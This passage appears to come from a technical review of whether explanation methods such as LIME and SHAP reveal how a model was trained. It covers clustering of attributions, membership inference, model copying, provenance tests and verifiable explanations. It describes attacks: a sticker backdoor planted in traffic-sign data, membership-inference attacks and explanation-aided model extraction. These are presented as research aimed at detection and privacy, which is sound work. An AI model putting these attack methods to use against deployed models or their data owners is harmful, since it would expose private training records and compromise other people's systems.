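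The squared error can't tell us how many groups there are, because the lowest achievable error keeps falling as $k$ rises. A common alternative is the silhouette score. For each vector, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the score of a grouping is the average over all vectors. A vector with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$ has a silhouette of 0.8. The score is undefined for a single group, so an investigator who simply picks the highest score always finds at least two.

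A fairly high silhouette score doesn't require a gap between the groups. If vectors are spread evenly along a straight line, cutting the line in half gives a score of 0.63, and cutting it into thirds gives 0.59, although there is nothing special about where the cuts fall.

To check whether the groups match known training histories, one can count pairs of models. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share both a group and a history, $P$ the number that share a group, $Q$ the number that share a history, and $N$ the number of all pairs. The adjusted Rand index is

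$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - PQ/N}{(P+Q)/2 - PQ/N},$$

where $PQ/N$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. Suppose there are three models with history A and three with history B, and the clustering puts one B model in with the A models. Then $S = 4$, $P = 7$, $Q = 6$ and $N = 15$, so the index is only 0.32 even though five of the six models are in the right place. Computing the index requires the true histories. A researcher can use it to test the method on shadow models, but the regulator can't compute it for the 60 lenders.

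### How k-means can miss the training history

In the earlier example about removing outliers, the two histories' average attributions differed by 0.2 for income and 0.2 for savings, a squared distance of 0.08. Suppose an incidental setting also moves the attribution for age between −1 and 1, and half the developers in each group use each value of the setting.

Dividing $n$ vectors into shares $p$ and $1-p$, whose averages are a distance $d$ apart, reduces the squared error by

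$$n\,p(1-p)\,d^2 .$$

Splitting the models by history therefore removes $n \times 0.25 \times 0.08 = 0.02n$. Splitting them by the setting removes $n \times 0.25 \times 4 = n$, 50 times as much. With 60 models, k-means would put the two values of the setting in separate groups, and the adjusted Rand index for history would be about −0.02.

The regulator would get no warning of this. If retraining moves the scores for income and savings with a standard deviation of 0.1, the silhouette score for two groups is almost 0.9. Four groups would also separate most of the models by history, but the score would drop to roughly 0.4, so someone who chose the number of groups by silhouette score would stop at two. Clustering again within each group, or looking at the lower branches of a hierarchical tree, may therefore help.

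Another option is to divide each attribution by its standard deviation across the models, which narrowly works in the example. History accounts for half the variance of the scores for income and savings, so splitting by history now removes about as much error as splitting by the setting. K-means can remove slightly more error than an exact split by history, because it can move models that overlap with the other history into the nearer group. The best grouping then puts about 92% of the models with the right history, for an index of about 0.71. But if the setting changed the attributions of five features instead of one, splitting by the setting would remove five times as much error, and k-means would again fail to recover the history.

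The groups can also match the histories for the wrong reason. If every developer who removed outliers also used the same value of the setting, the index would be close to 1, and the regulator might conclude that removing outliers caused a difference that actually came from the setting.

### EvoXplain and the strength of regularisation

Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, clustered models by their attributions to see whether repeated training leads to distinct kinds of explanation. Bensmail later renamed the preprint *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, and its interpretation changed a good deal from this first version.

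The first version used records of 569 breast tumours and records of about 7,200 criminal defendants from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. Bensmail split each dataset into training and test records in ten ways and trained 1,000 logistic regressions per split. Bensmail then averaged each model's absolute SHAP values over the test records, scaled the resulting vector to length 1, and grouped the models' vectors with k-means.

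The random seed makes no difference to logistic regressions like these, so the models within a split differ only in $C$, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. A small $C$ means a strong penalty on large weights.

The groups were ranges of $C$. In one split of the tumour data, k-means put the 556 models with $C$ up to 1.67 in one group and the 444 models with $C$ from 1.68 upwards in the other. Clustering therefore recovered a training setting without labels, but the task was about as easy as it can be, because only $C$ varied. There is also little sign that the models formed two distinct kinds. The silhouette score for this split was 0.608 with two groups and 0.566 with three, close to the scores for points spread evenly along a line.

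As a control, Bensmail trained 1,000 models per split with $C$ fixed at 1 and found a single group every time. This was inevitable because the models in each split were practically identical. The control confirms that $C$ caused the variation, but it can't show whether the groups found when $C$ varied are distinct.

| Version and data | Explainer | Number of groups | Silhouette score | Relation to $C$ |
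|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, breast tumours | SHAP | 2 or 3 | 0.54–0.65 | Separate ranges |
| First, COMPAS | SHAP | 2 | 0.82–0.83 | Separate ranges |
| Revised, breast tumours | SHAP | 2 | 0.76–0.82 | Both groups span the full range |
| Revised, COMPAS | SHAP | 2 | 0.73–0.91 | Both groups span the full range |
| Latest, cancer genes | LIME | 2 in every split | 0.25 | A single cut in 98 of 100 splits |
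| Latest, cancer genes | SHAP | Most often 3 | 0.67 with 3 groups | Mostly separate ranges |

In the revised version, Bensmail argued that the groups were genuinely different explanations, because models with similar values of $C$ could fall in either group. This is hard to believe because, with the data and preprocessing fixed, a logistic regression of this kind changes smoothly with $C$, so models with nearly equal $C$ should have nearly equal attributions. Something else may have varied between the runs, but then fixing $C$ should still have left more than one group, and it again produced only one. Alternatively, the recorded values of $C$ may have been matched to the wrong models.

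The latest version no longer makes this claim. It describes attributions as changing continuously with $C$, with fairly consistent explanations at each end of the range. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 splits of the data and 100 values of $C$ per split. Models at the two ends shared about 34 of their 50 most important genes, while their average accuracy differed by only about 0.2 percentage points.

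The LIME and SHAP clusterings both had a boundary at about the same value of $C$, but they differed in the number of groups. With SHAP, the silhouette score was highest for three groups in 50 splits, for two in 18, for four in 17 and for five or more in 15. Bensmail concludes that the data don't determine how finely to divide the path. LIME consistently gave two groups, but its silhouette score was too low for this to be strong evidence of two kinds of model.

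Two of Bensmail's checks suggest that the number of groups is not a reliable count of training histories. In one, Bensmail shuffled the labels so that the models could learn nothing useful about tumours, and the procedure still found two groups on average. In the other, Bensmail made artificial data with two interchangeable copies of one informative feature. K-means split 50 models into five groups, which differed only in how they divided attribution between the copies, from 98% for the first copy down to 5%. The data allowed two simple solutions and a continuous range of mixtures between them, and nothing in it corresponded to five groups.

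### Groups among models that differ only in their seed

Bensmail also trained 100 deep networks on each of 100 splits of the gene data, changing only the random seed within a split. The networks' LIME attributions formed a single group in every split. With SHAP attributions, k-means produced a second group in 79 splits, but it contained only two to seven of the 100 networks, and these were about as accurate as the rest.

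The attributions of this small group pointed in roughly the opposite direction. All the networks in a split had the same training data, but an investigator might wrongly attribute the reversal to reversed labels in that data. The reversal may not affect the predictions. SHAP explained the network's raw score for one class, while LIME explained the probability. If a network adds the same amount to the raw scores of both classes, its probabilities stay the same but the SHAP values can change. An investigator could avoid this problem by explaining the difference between the two raw scores, which determines the probability.

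Gradient-boosted trees that differed only in their seed formed one group in all 100 splits with LIME and in 99 with SHAP. These results fit Watson and colleagues' finding that a discriminator can separate networks trained with different seeds, because each network can be recognisable even if the networks don't fall into a few distinct groups.

### Do models trained on different data form groups?

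A direct test would train perhaps ten models on each of several datasets, compute attributions for all of them on the same reference inputs, cluster the attributions, and compare the clusters with the datasets using the adjusted Rand index. It should also compute the index for architecture and other settings, to check that the clusters don't match those better.

Some of Bensmail's results come close to such a test. The first two versions include plots that combine the attribution vectors from all ten splits, each with a different sample of training records. In the revised version's plot for COMPAS, the models from each split form a separate track. This suggests that attributions can reflect which sample a developer used, even when all the samples come from the same population. But Bensmail computed the SHAP values on each split's own test records, so the reference inputs changed along with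 the training data, which may partly explain the separate tracks.

Bensmail didn't cluster the combined vectors in these plots. K-means could easily have cut across the tracks, putting strongly penalised models from every split in one group and weakly penalised ones in another. A method that can follow curved groups would have a better chance of recovering the splits. In an appendix to the latest version, Bensmail clustered 400 vectors from 20 splits together for the check with shuffled labels, but didn't compare the groups with the splits.

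Another experiment is relevant to whether a model can be identified from its pooled explanations. Bensmail reconstructed a published workflow for predicting which tumours resist radiation, and refitted it on 20 random samples of the same 915 tumours. Lists of the 50 most important genes shared about 47 genes when they came from one model applied to two separate sets of 40 patients, but only about ten when they came from two models applied to the same 40 patients.

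With a gap this large, clustering would probably sort the lists by source model almost perfectly if each list averages over dozens of patients, as these did. It is less clear whether the lists would reveal the training data, because the experiment trained only one model on each sample and so can't show how much two models trained on the same sample would differ. If their lists also shared only ten genes, clustering could still tell the models apart but wouldn't group them by training sample.

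The clearest success is the backdoor test by Jia and colleagues, which used LIME explanations to separate honest servers from malicious ones without labelled examples. It misclassified only one server in 15 runs, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers. If we treat the flagged servers in each run as one cluster and the rest as another, the adjusted Rand index is 1.0 for 14 runs and 0.75 for the other.

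But those models shared an architecture and a partly trained starting point, whereas the regulator's 60 lenders probably trained different types of model from scratch. Clusters of the lenders' models are therefore likely to reflect architecture first, as the nearest neighbours in *Bad Citrus* mostly did. Comparing only models of the same type would remove this problem but might leave too few models to form groups.

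### Groups within a single model

Gramegna and Giudici (2021), in *SHAP and LIME*, clustered companies instead of models. They trained one gradient-boosted model to predict which small and medium-sized Italian companies would default, using about 139,000 records, including 27,200 defaults. They then explained the model's predictions for the held-out 30% of records and clustered the companies by their attributions to 46 features. They also trained random forests to predict default from the attributions.

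| Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score, k-means | 0.143 | 0.370 |
| Silhouette score, spectral clustering | 0.141 | 0.370 |
| Davies–Bouldin index, k-means | 2.325 | 1.126 |
| Davies–Bouldin index, spectral clustering | 2.329 | 1.106 |
| AUC of random forests predicting default | 0.839 | 0.864 |

The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread within groups with the distance between their centres, so a lower score is better. SHAP did better than LIME on every measure, and Gramegna and Giudici conclude that it is better at discriminating between companies. LIME's random noise may explain part of the gap, since noise across 46 features makes any groups less compact.

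For both explainers, the silhouette score was highest with two groups, the smallest number Gramegna and Giudici tried. They consider this consistent with the two outcomes, default and no default, but don't report how many defaults fell into each group. Bensmail's minimum silhouette score of 0.15 would have ruled out any division of the companies by their LIME scores.

Yet the random forests predicted default from the same LIME scores with an AUC of 0.839. So attributions can contain a lot of information about a label even when they barely form groups, and the same could be true of training history. If the regulator finds no groups among the 60 models, the lenders may still have used dissimilar data.

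The companies' groups can't reveal different training histories, because there was only one model. An investigator who has the training data can still group one model's attributions to look for unusual training examples. Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies spectral clustering to heatmaps to find the strategies a network uses. An unexpected strategy may lead the investigator to a spurious signal in the training images.

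Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, tested a related method for finding poisoned training images, using German traffic signs. They put a small yellow-green sticker on some images of 50 km/h signs, labelled them as 80 km/h, and trained a network on the altered data. The network then classified 50 km/h signs with the sticker as 80 km/h signs.

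1. Take all the training images labelled 80 km/h. The method assumes that the investigator already suspects this class.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers to the pixels, and keep the pixels that account for 99% of the total relevance.
3. Compare the heatmaps using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which depends on the shape of the pattern but not on its position or rotation. Heatmaps that highlight the sticker can therefore be close even if the sticker is in different places.
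4. Divide the heatmaps into two groups with k-means.

They compared this with Activation Clustering, an existing method that applies k-means to the activity of a hidden layer:

| Poisoned share of the class | Accuracy, hidden layer | Accuracy, heatmaps | Poisoned images found, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 94.8% | 99.96% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 76.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 99.3% | 92.9% |
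| 5% | 57.9% | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| 2% | 52.9% | 52.9% | 0% |

The heatmaps worked very well down to a share of 5%. Unlike Cardozo and colleagues, Schulth and colleagues needed no labelled models, only the suspect network and its training images. But an outside investigator often can't access those images.

With 2% of the images poisoned, the method found none of them and flagged about 46% of the clean ones, although the sticker still fooled the network every time. The poisoned group may be too small for k-means to separate. Separating a group that makes up a share $p$ of the images reduces the squared error in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.22 at 33%, 0.05 at 5% and 0.02 at 2%. When the poisoned group is small enough, k-means can reduce the error more by dividing the clean images into two large groups, perhaps by brightness or viewing angle.

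K-means with two groups would split even a class with no poisoned images, so the investigator has to look at the images in each group before concluding anything. A sticker is easy to recognise when the images are side by side. If the contamination were harder to see, the investigator could train a new network without the smaller group and test whether the suspicious behaviour disappears.

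## Do attributions reveal more about training than predictions do?

An investigator has to query the model on thousands of altered inputs to compute a single LIME explanation. All the information about the model in that explanation comes from the model's outputs on those inputs, so a test that used the outputs directly could in principle do at least as well. Attributions can contain extra information only if they come from someone with access to more than the outputs, such as a provider who has the model's gradients or training data.

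### The limit on LIME and sampled SHAP

*SoK* writes an explanation as $e(x) = \phi(f_D, x; R)$, where $f_D$ is a model trained on data $D$ and $R$ stands for any other resources the explainer uses. LIME and sampled SHAP depend on the model only through its outputs, and the investigator supplies $R$, which consists of the settings, the background data and the random draws.

Let $H$ be the training history, $Y$ the outputs on all the queries, and $U$ the investigator's choices, made without knowing $H$. The attributions $A$ are a function of $Y$ and $U$, so by a standard result called the data-processing inequality,

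$$I(H; A) \le I(H; Y, U) = I(H; Y \mid U),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has saved the outputs can compute the attributions from them, apply the attribution test and get the same answer. No attribution test can therefore beat the best test based on the outputs.

Attributions often contain less information than predictions do. In the earlier example of a patient with a fever and a cough, SHAP with healthy patients as background data gave the same scores for a model that requires both symptoms and a model that adds 40 for each. But to compute these scores, the investigator had to query both models on a patient with only a fever. The first model output 0 and the second output 40, which is enough to tell them apart.

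The limit applies only if both tests use the same queries. Comparing 500 explanations with 500 predictions isn't equal, because the explanations use far more outputs. Comparing Zest with output scores on the complete images alone has the same problem. *SoK* recommends that studies of model copying state whether they count requests to the provider or all evaluations of the model, since one request for an explanation may involve thousands of evaluations.

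### Why attributions may still be easier to use

The best test on the outputs requires knowing their distribution under each training history. An investigator has to estimate that distribution from shadow models, which is much harder with 10,000 outputs than with 20 attributions.

Suppose the average outputs of two training histories are four standard deviations apart, measured across all 10,000 outputs together, and retraining varies each output independently and by the same amount. An investigator who knew both averages exactly could assign about 98% of models to the right history by choosing the one with the nearer average. An investigator who estimated the averages from ten shadow models per history would be right only about 57% of the time, because small errors in thousands of estimated averages add up.

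Suppose LIME condenses these outputs into 20 attributions and loses part of the signal, leaving the averages only three standard deviations apart. The best possible accuracy falls to 93%, but ten shadow models per history are enough to reach about 88%. The gap would usually be smaller in practice, because outputs on similar copies are strongly correlated, so they don't behave like 10,000 separate numbers. Another summary of the outputs might work as well as LIME's.

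Attributions are also easier for people to read. A high score for "Posting" made the problem with the newsgroup classifier obvious, but a reader would have learned very little from a list of 5,000 probabilities.

### When the provider returns gradients

A gradient contains one number for every input feature, so one gradient can reveal much more than one prediction. *SoK* reports that Milli and colleagues needed only one gradient to recover all the weights of a linear model. They also trained a copy of a small network that recognises handwritten digits to 95% accuracy, which took 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 predicted labels.

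An investigator without access to a model's gradient can approximate it by adjusting each feature slightly and recording the change in output. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes 3,073 queries, and it works only if the model returns precise scores. Access to plain gradients therefore mainly reduces the number of queries needed.

Some gradient-based methods can reveal things that predictions would not, no matter how many were collected. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the activity of a hidden layer. Two networks with identical outputs for every possible input can still have different hidden layers, so Grad-CAM can produce different heatmaps for them.

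### Training counts inside Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP attributions can also depend on more than the model's outputs, because one version of the algorithm uses the number of training examples in each branch. When a feature is absent, this version, by Lundberg and colleagues, follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights each by its share of the training examples that reached the split.

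How much could this reveal? Take a tree that first asks about fever and then, for patients with a fever, about cough. It outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Let $p$ be the share of training patients with a fever, and $q$ the share of those who also had a cough. The tree's expected output is

- $80pq$ when neither symptom is known
- $80q$ when only the fever is known
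- $80p$ when only the cough is known
- $80$ when both are known.

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = 40(1-p)(1+q), \qquad \phi_{\text{cough}} = 40(1-q)(1+p).$$

If half the training patients had a fever and half of those had a cough, the attributions for fever and cough are both 30. If only 20% had a fever, the attributions become 48 for fever and 24 for cough, although the tree's predictions don't change.

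An investigator who knows the structure of the tree can work backwards. The attributions add up to 72, so the starting value is $80 - 72 = 8$ and $pq = 0.1$. The attributions differ by $80(q-p) = 24$, so $q - p = 0.3$. The only solution with positive shares is $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$. The investigator can therefore recover, from one explanation, two exact facts about the training data that the predictions don't contain.

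Real models combine many trees, so recovering the counts would be much harder. The attributions also reveal only proportions, so entering every record twice would leave them unchanged. An investigator who has the model file can usually read the counts from it. The extra information is therefore most useful when a provider returns Tree SHAP scores but keeps the model secret.

### Training quartiles inside LIME

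LIME's default grouping of numeric columns can disclose training data more directly. A LIME explanation might score "income between 31 and 44", where 31 and 44 are quartiles of the background data. If the provider used the training data as background data, these numbers are quartiles of the training data.

This could help test whether a lender used recession records. If income is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the medians of two samples of 10,000 borrowers from the same population typically differ by about 0.35. If the recession lowered median income by 2, the shift would be clear from the bin edges.

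The edges might identify a particular file. A dataset with 30 continuous features has 90 quartiles, and if a provider's edges matched all 90 to several decimal places, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. But it would show only that the provider fitted the explainer on that file, and the provider could have trained the model on other data.

### Does the extra information help someone copy a model?

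*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang et al., 2026) tests what explanations add when someone copies a model by querying it. Copying a model differs from inferring how it was trained, but the experiments separate the value of the explanations from that of the queries unusually well.

Magara and colleagues started from an existing attack called Autolycus. The copier begins with a few records, requests an explanation for each, changes the features ranked highest in the explanation, and queries the model on the changed records. The copier then trains a new model on all the answers. Magara and colleagues tested six tabular datasets with five types of model, 30 combinations in all, and measured how often the copy agreed with the original on held-out records.

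| Change to the attack | Average change in agreement, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choose features by SHAP ranking instead of at random | −0.16 | −1.77 to 1.35 |
| Choose features by LIME ranking instead of at random | −0.64 | −2.53 to 1.18 |
| Step from LIME's bin edges instead of the current value | +6.66 | 2.70 to 11.14 |
| Use the provider's bin edges instead of the copier's own | −0.71 | −1.51 to 0.01 |

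The attribution rankings had no overall benefit, though for particular models they raised agreement by up to about 10 points or lowered it by up to about 15. Magara and colleagues used the attributions only to choose which features to change, so the sizes of the scores might be useful in some other way.

The bin edges helped, by as much as 41 points for a logistic regression that recommends crops. But the copier could compute equally useful edges from their own data. For the crop model, 17 records, one for each crop, were enough for almost the whole benefit. (The last row of the table covers only the 12 combinations in which the edges clearly helped.)

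In the most direct comparison with a prediction-only attack, the copier chose features at random and used their own edges instead of the provider's rankings and edges. Average agreement was 76.8%, compared with 76.3% for the attack with explanations. The attack with explanations even had an advantage, because the query budget didn't count the model evaluations needed to compute the explanations.

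The provider's edges had a clear advantage only when the copier's data were badly incomplete. When the copier had records for just 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 handwritten digits, the provider's edges beat the copier's by an average of 5.4 points and were better in all eight combinations tested. This is consistent with the edges being information about the provider's data, from which someone who already has similar data learns little.

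### Was a particular record in the training data?

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a model was trained on a particular record. It provides the most direct comparisons between attributions and predictions as evidence about training, because inferring membership from predictions is already well studied. Models tend to be more accurate and more confident on records they were trained on.

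Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used six datasets to test whether attributions reveal if a record was in the training set. Their attack labels a record a member if the scores in its attribution vector have low variance. Half the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The idea is that training pushes the model's decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, small changes to the input hardly affect the output, so the gradient is small. In a model with a logistic output, for example, the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is about 21 times smaller for a record with a predicted probability of 0.99 than for one at 0.7.

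Gradients revealed training-set membership on two datasets with many features, one of shopping records and one of hospital stays in Texas. The models had overfitted both datasets. On the Texas data, model accuracy was 98% on training records and 52% on new ones. The attack based on gradient variance didn't work on images, where the variance differs too much from one image to the next. No attack worked on two datasets with few features, even when it used the model's loss (its error on the record). The models had hardly overfitted these datasets.

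Shokri and colleagues also gave a classifier the explanation, the prediction and the loss together. The classifier did no better than with the most informative of the three alone, and they found no evidence that explanations add information once the attacker knows the loss. This makes sense if a small gradient is mostly another sign of a confident prediction, as in the logistic example.

They found that gradient-based attributions leak more than those based on perturbed inputs. With SmoothGrad and LIME, their attacks were no better than guessing. But LIME is slow, so they tested it only on models trained on 1,000 records. On the shopping data, the gradient attack also failed on models this small, so the LIME attack's failure there is weak evidence that LIME leaks less. The Texas data provide better evidence, because the gradient attack worked on the same small models while the LIME attack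 still did no better than guessing.

### Newer attacks and their baselines

Average accuracy can hide a serious leak, since an attack may identify a few training-set members with near certainty and guess on the rest. Newer work therefore reports the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members.

Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, 2024) developed a stronger attack and tested it on image classifiers they fine-tuned from pre-trained networks. For each record, the attacker trains shadow models with and without it. The attacker then reduces each model's attributions for the record to one number, such as the sum of their absolute values, and computes how much more likely the target model's number is if the record was in the training set than if it wasn't.

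*DeepLeak* took another approach in 2026 and trained a discriminator on the attribution vectors of a single shadow model. The table compares results for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Attributions | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Same attack using loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Gradient times input | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | 2.6% | 5.4% |
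| Huang and colleagues | SHAP, approximated with gradients | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| *DeepLeak*, non-members from the same distribution | LIME | 0.37% | – |
| *DeepLeak*, non-members from the same distribution | SHAP | 0.41% | – |
| *DeepLeak*, non-members from another distribution | LIME | 10.26% | – |
| *DeepLeak*, non-members from another distribution | SHAP | 5.04% | – |

The first row is the best evidence here that attributions can reveal more about a record than the corresponding prediction does. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack also found 15.6% of members, compared with 9.5% using the loss. Unlike the loss, the attack doesn't require the record's true label.

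It is still only one comparison, and Huang and colleagues call it a brief proof of concept. The loss baseline may also be weaker than necessary, because their method assumes normally distributed values. The loss can't fall below zero and is close to zero for most confident predictions, so transforming it first might improve the baseline. Huang and colleagues leave open whether combining attributions with the loss would beat either alone. Integrated Gradients and the SHAP approximation did worse than the loss, so the advantage doesn't extend to gradient-based attributions in general.

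Even the 9.3% attack is convincing only if the person it flags was already reasonably likely to be in the training set. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in the training set, the attack would correctly flag about 93 people and wrongly flag about 99. Huang and colleagues also found that the attack did little better than guessing when the developer fine-tuned the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result.

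*DeepLeak*'s figure of 10.26% for LIME, which seems to contradict the finding by Shokri and colleagues that LIME reveals nothing, depends heavily on how the researchers trained the discriminator. They drew the shadow model's members from the same distribution as the target's training data but its non-members from a different one. When members and non-members came from the same distribution, the figure was only 0.37%.

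A discriminator trained in this way may learn to recognise where an image came from instead of whether the model has seen it. If the non-members in the final test also came from a different source, the attack could succeed without detecting membership. The attacker also had an unusual advantage, because the shadow model's training images were a subset of the target's. When the two models had separate training images, LIME's figure fell to 4.6%, though SHAP's stayed at about 5%. The researchers also ran the attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result, which tends to exaggerate how well an attack works.

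*DeepLeak* compares its attack with other attacks that use explanations, so the results can't show whether LIME or SHAP reveals anything beyond what the predictions reveal. *SoK* argues that the right baseline is an attacker with the same knowledge and number of queries but without the explanation.

An attack by Liu and colleagues changes the pixels that an explainer ranks as most or least important and records how the model's confidence responds. *SoK* reports that the attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate on CIFAR-100, but that a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks. *DeepLeak* tested the Liu attack on CIFAR-10 and found 3.8% to 4.1% of members at the same false positive rate with all seven explainers. If explanations contributed much, we would expect the choice of explainer to make more difference. Most of the attack's success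 probably comes from the extra queries.

### Output-based tests with known error rates

Researchers have developed tests that use only a language model's outputs to infer where it came from. Some of these tests give a p-value or an error rate measured on many models, which attribution-based tests mostly lack.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model was derived from another, for instance by fine-tuning. They check whether the two models' outputs agree more than those of unrelated models do, and correct for multiple comparisons. On benchmarks with more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and they found 80% to 90% of all such models. Like Zest, the test depends on having suitable unrelated models for comparison, but its error rates were measured on hundreds of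 models.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require training shadow models for comparison. Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. A developer who shuffled the training data at random can therefore check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to the later texts. If the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's training run, every order of the texts was equally likely, so the developer can compute a p-value. In tests on over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-values were around $10^{-8}$ or lower in all but six cases.

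This test can also distinguish between shared data and descent from a particular training run, which are easy to confuse when using attribution distances. A model that another team trained on the same texts in a different random order would show no correlation with the developer's order, so a positive result is evidence of descent from the developer's run.

An attribution-based test could use the same idea. Before training, a developer could form 20 pairs of similar records and include one record from each pair, chosen by coin toss. If someone later copied the model, the developer could check how often the included record has the smaller gradient in the suspect model. For an unrelated model, this should happen in about half the pairs, and it would happen in 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. This p-value wouldn't depend on how much attributions vary between training runs. But the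 developer has to plan the test before training, and the suspect model's predictions might work as well as its gradients.

### Can a provider prove that an explanation is genuine?

Gradients, training counts and training quartiles can reveal more than the outputs do, but an outside investigator usually has to get them from the provider. A provider can return misleading explanations, so a test that uses its explanations depends on its honesty. Li and colleagues' check of preparation steps is one such test.

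*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation is correct that don't reveal its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, which fixes the weights but keeps them hidden. For each query, the provider returns the prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that both come from the committed model. The researchers developed versions of LIME suited to such proofs and tested them on neural networks and random forests.

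The proof certifies that the provider ran the agreed version of LIME correctly on the committed model, but not how the provider obtained the weights. A lender that trained its model on recession records and one that used normal records could both produce valid proofs for every explanation. An investigator would still need shadow models to infer the training history from the certified scores, and those scores would contain no more information than the outputs used to compute them.

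Certifying the training history would take a separate proof that a specific training procedure, run on a specific dataset, produces the committed weights. Even that proof might not show whether the developer used a particular record. Thudi and colleagues showed that a forged training log that omits the record can lead to the same weights, so a proof that only checks the steps in the log could accept the forgery.
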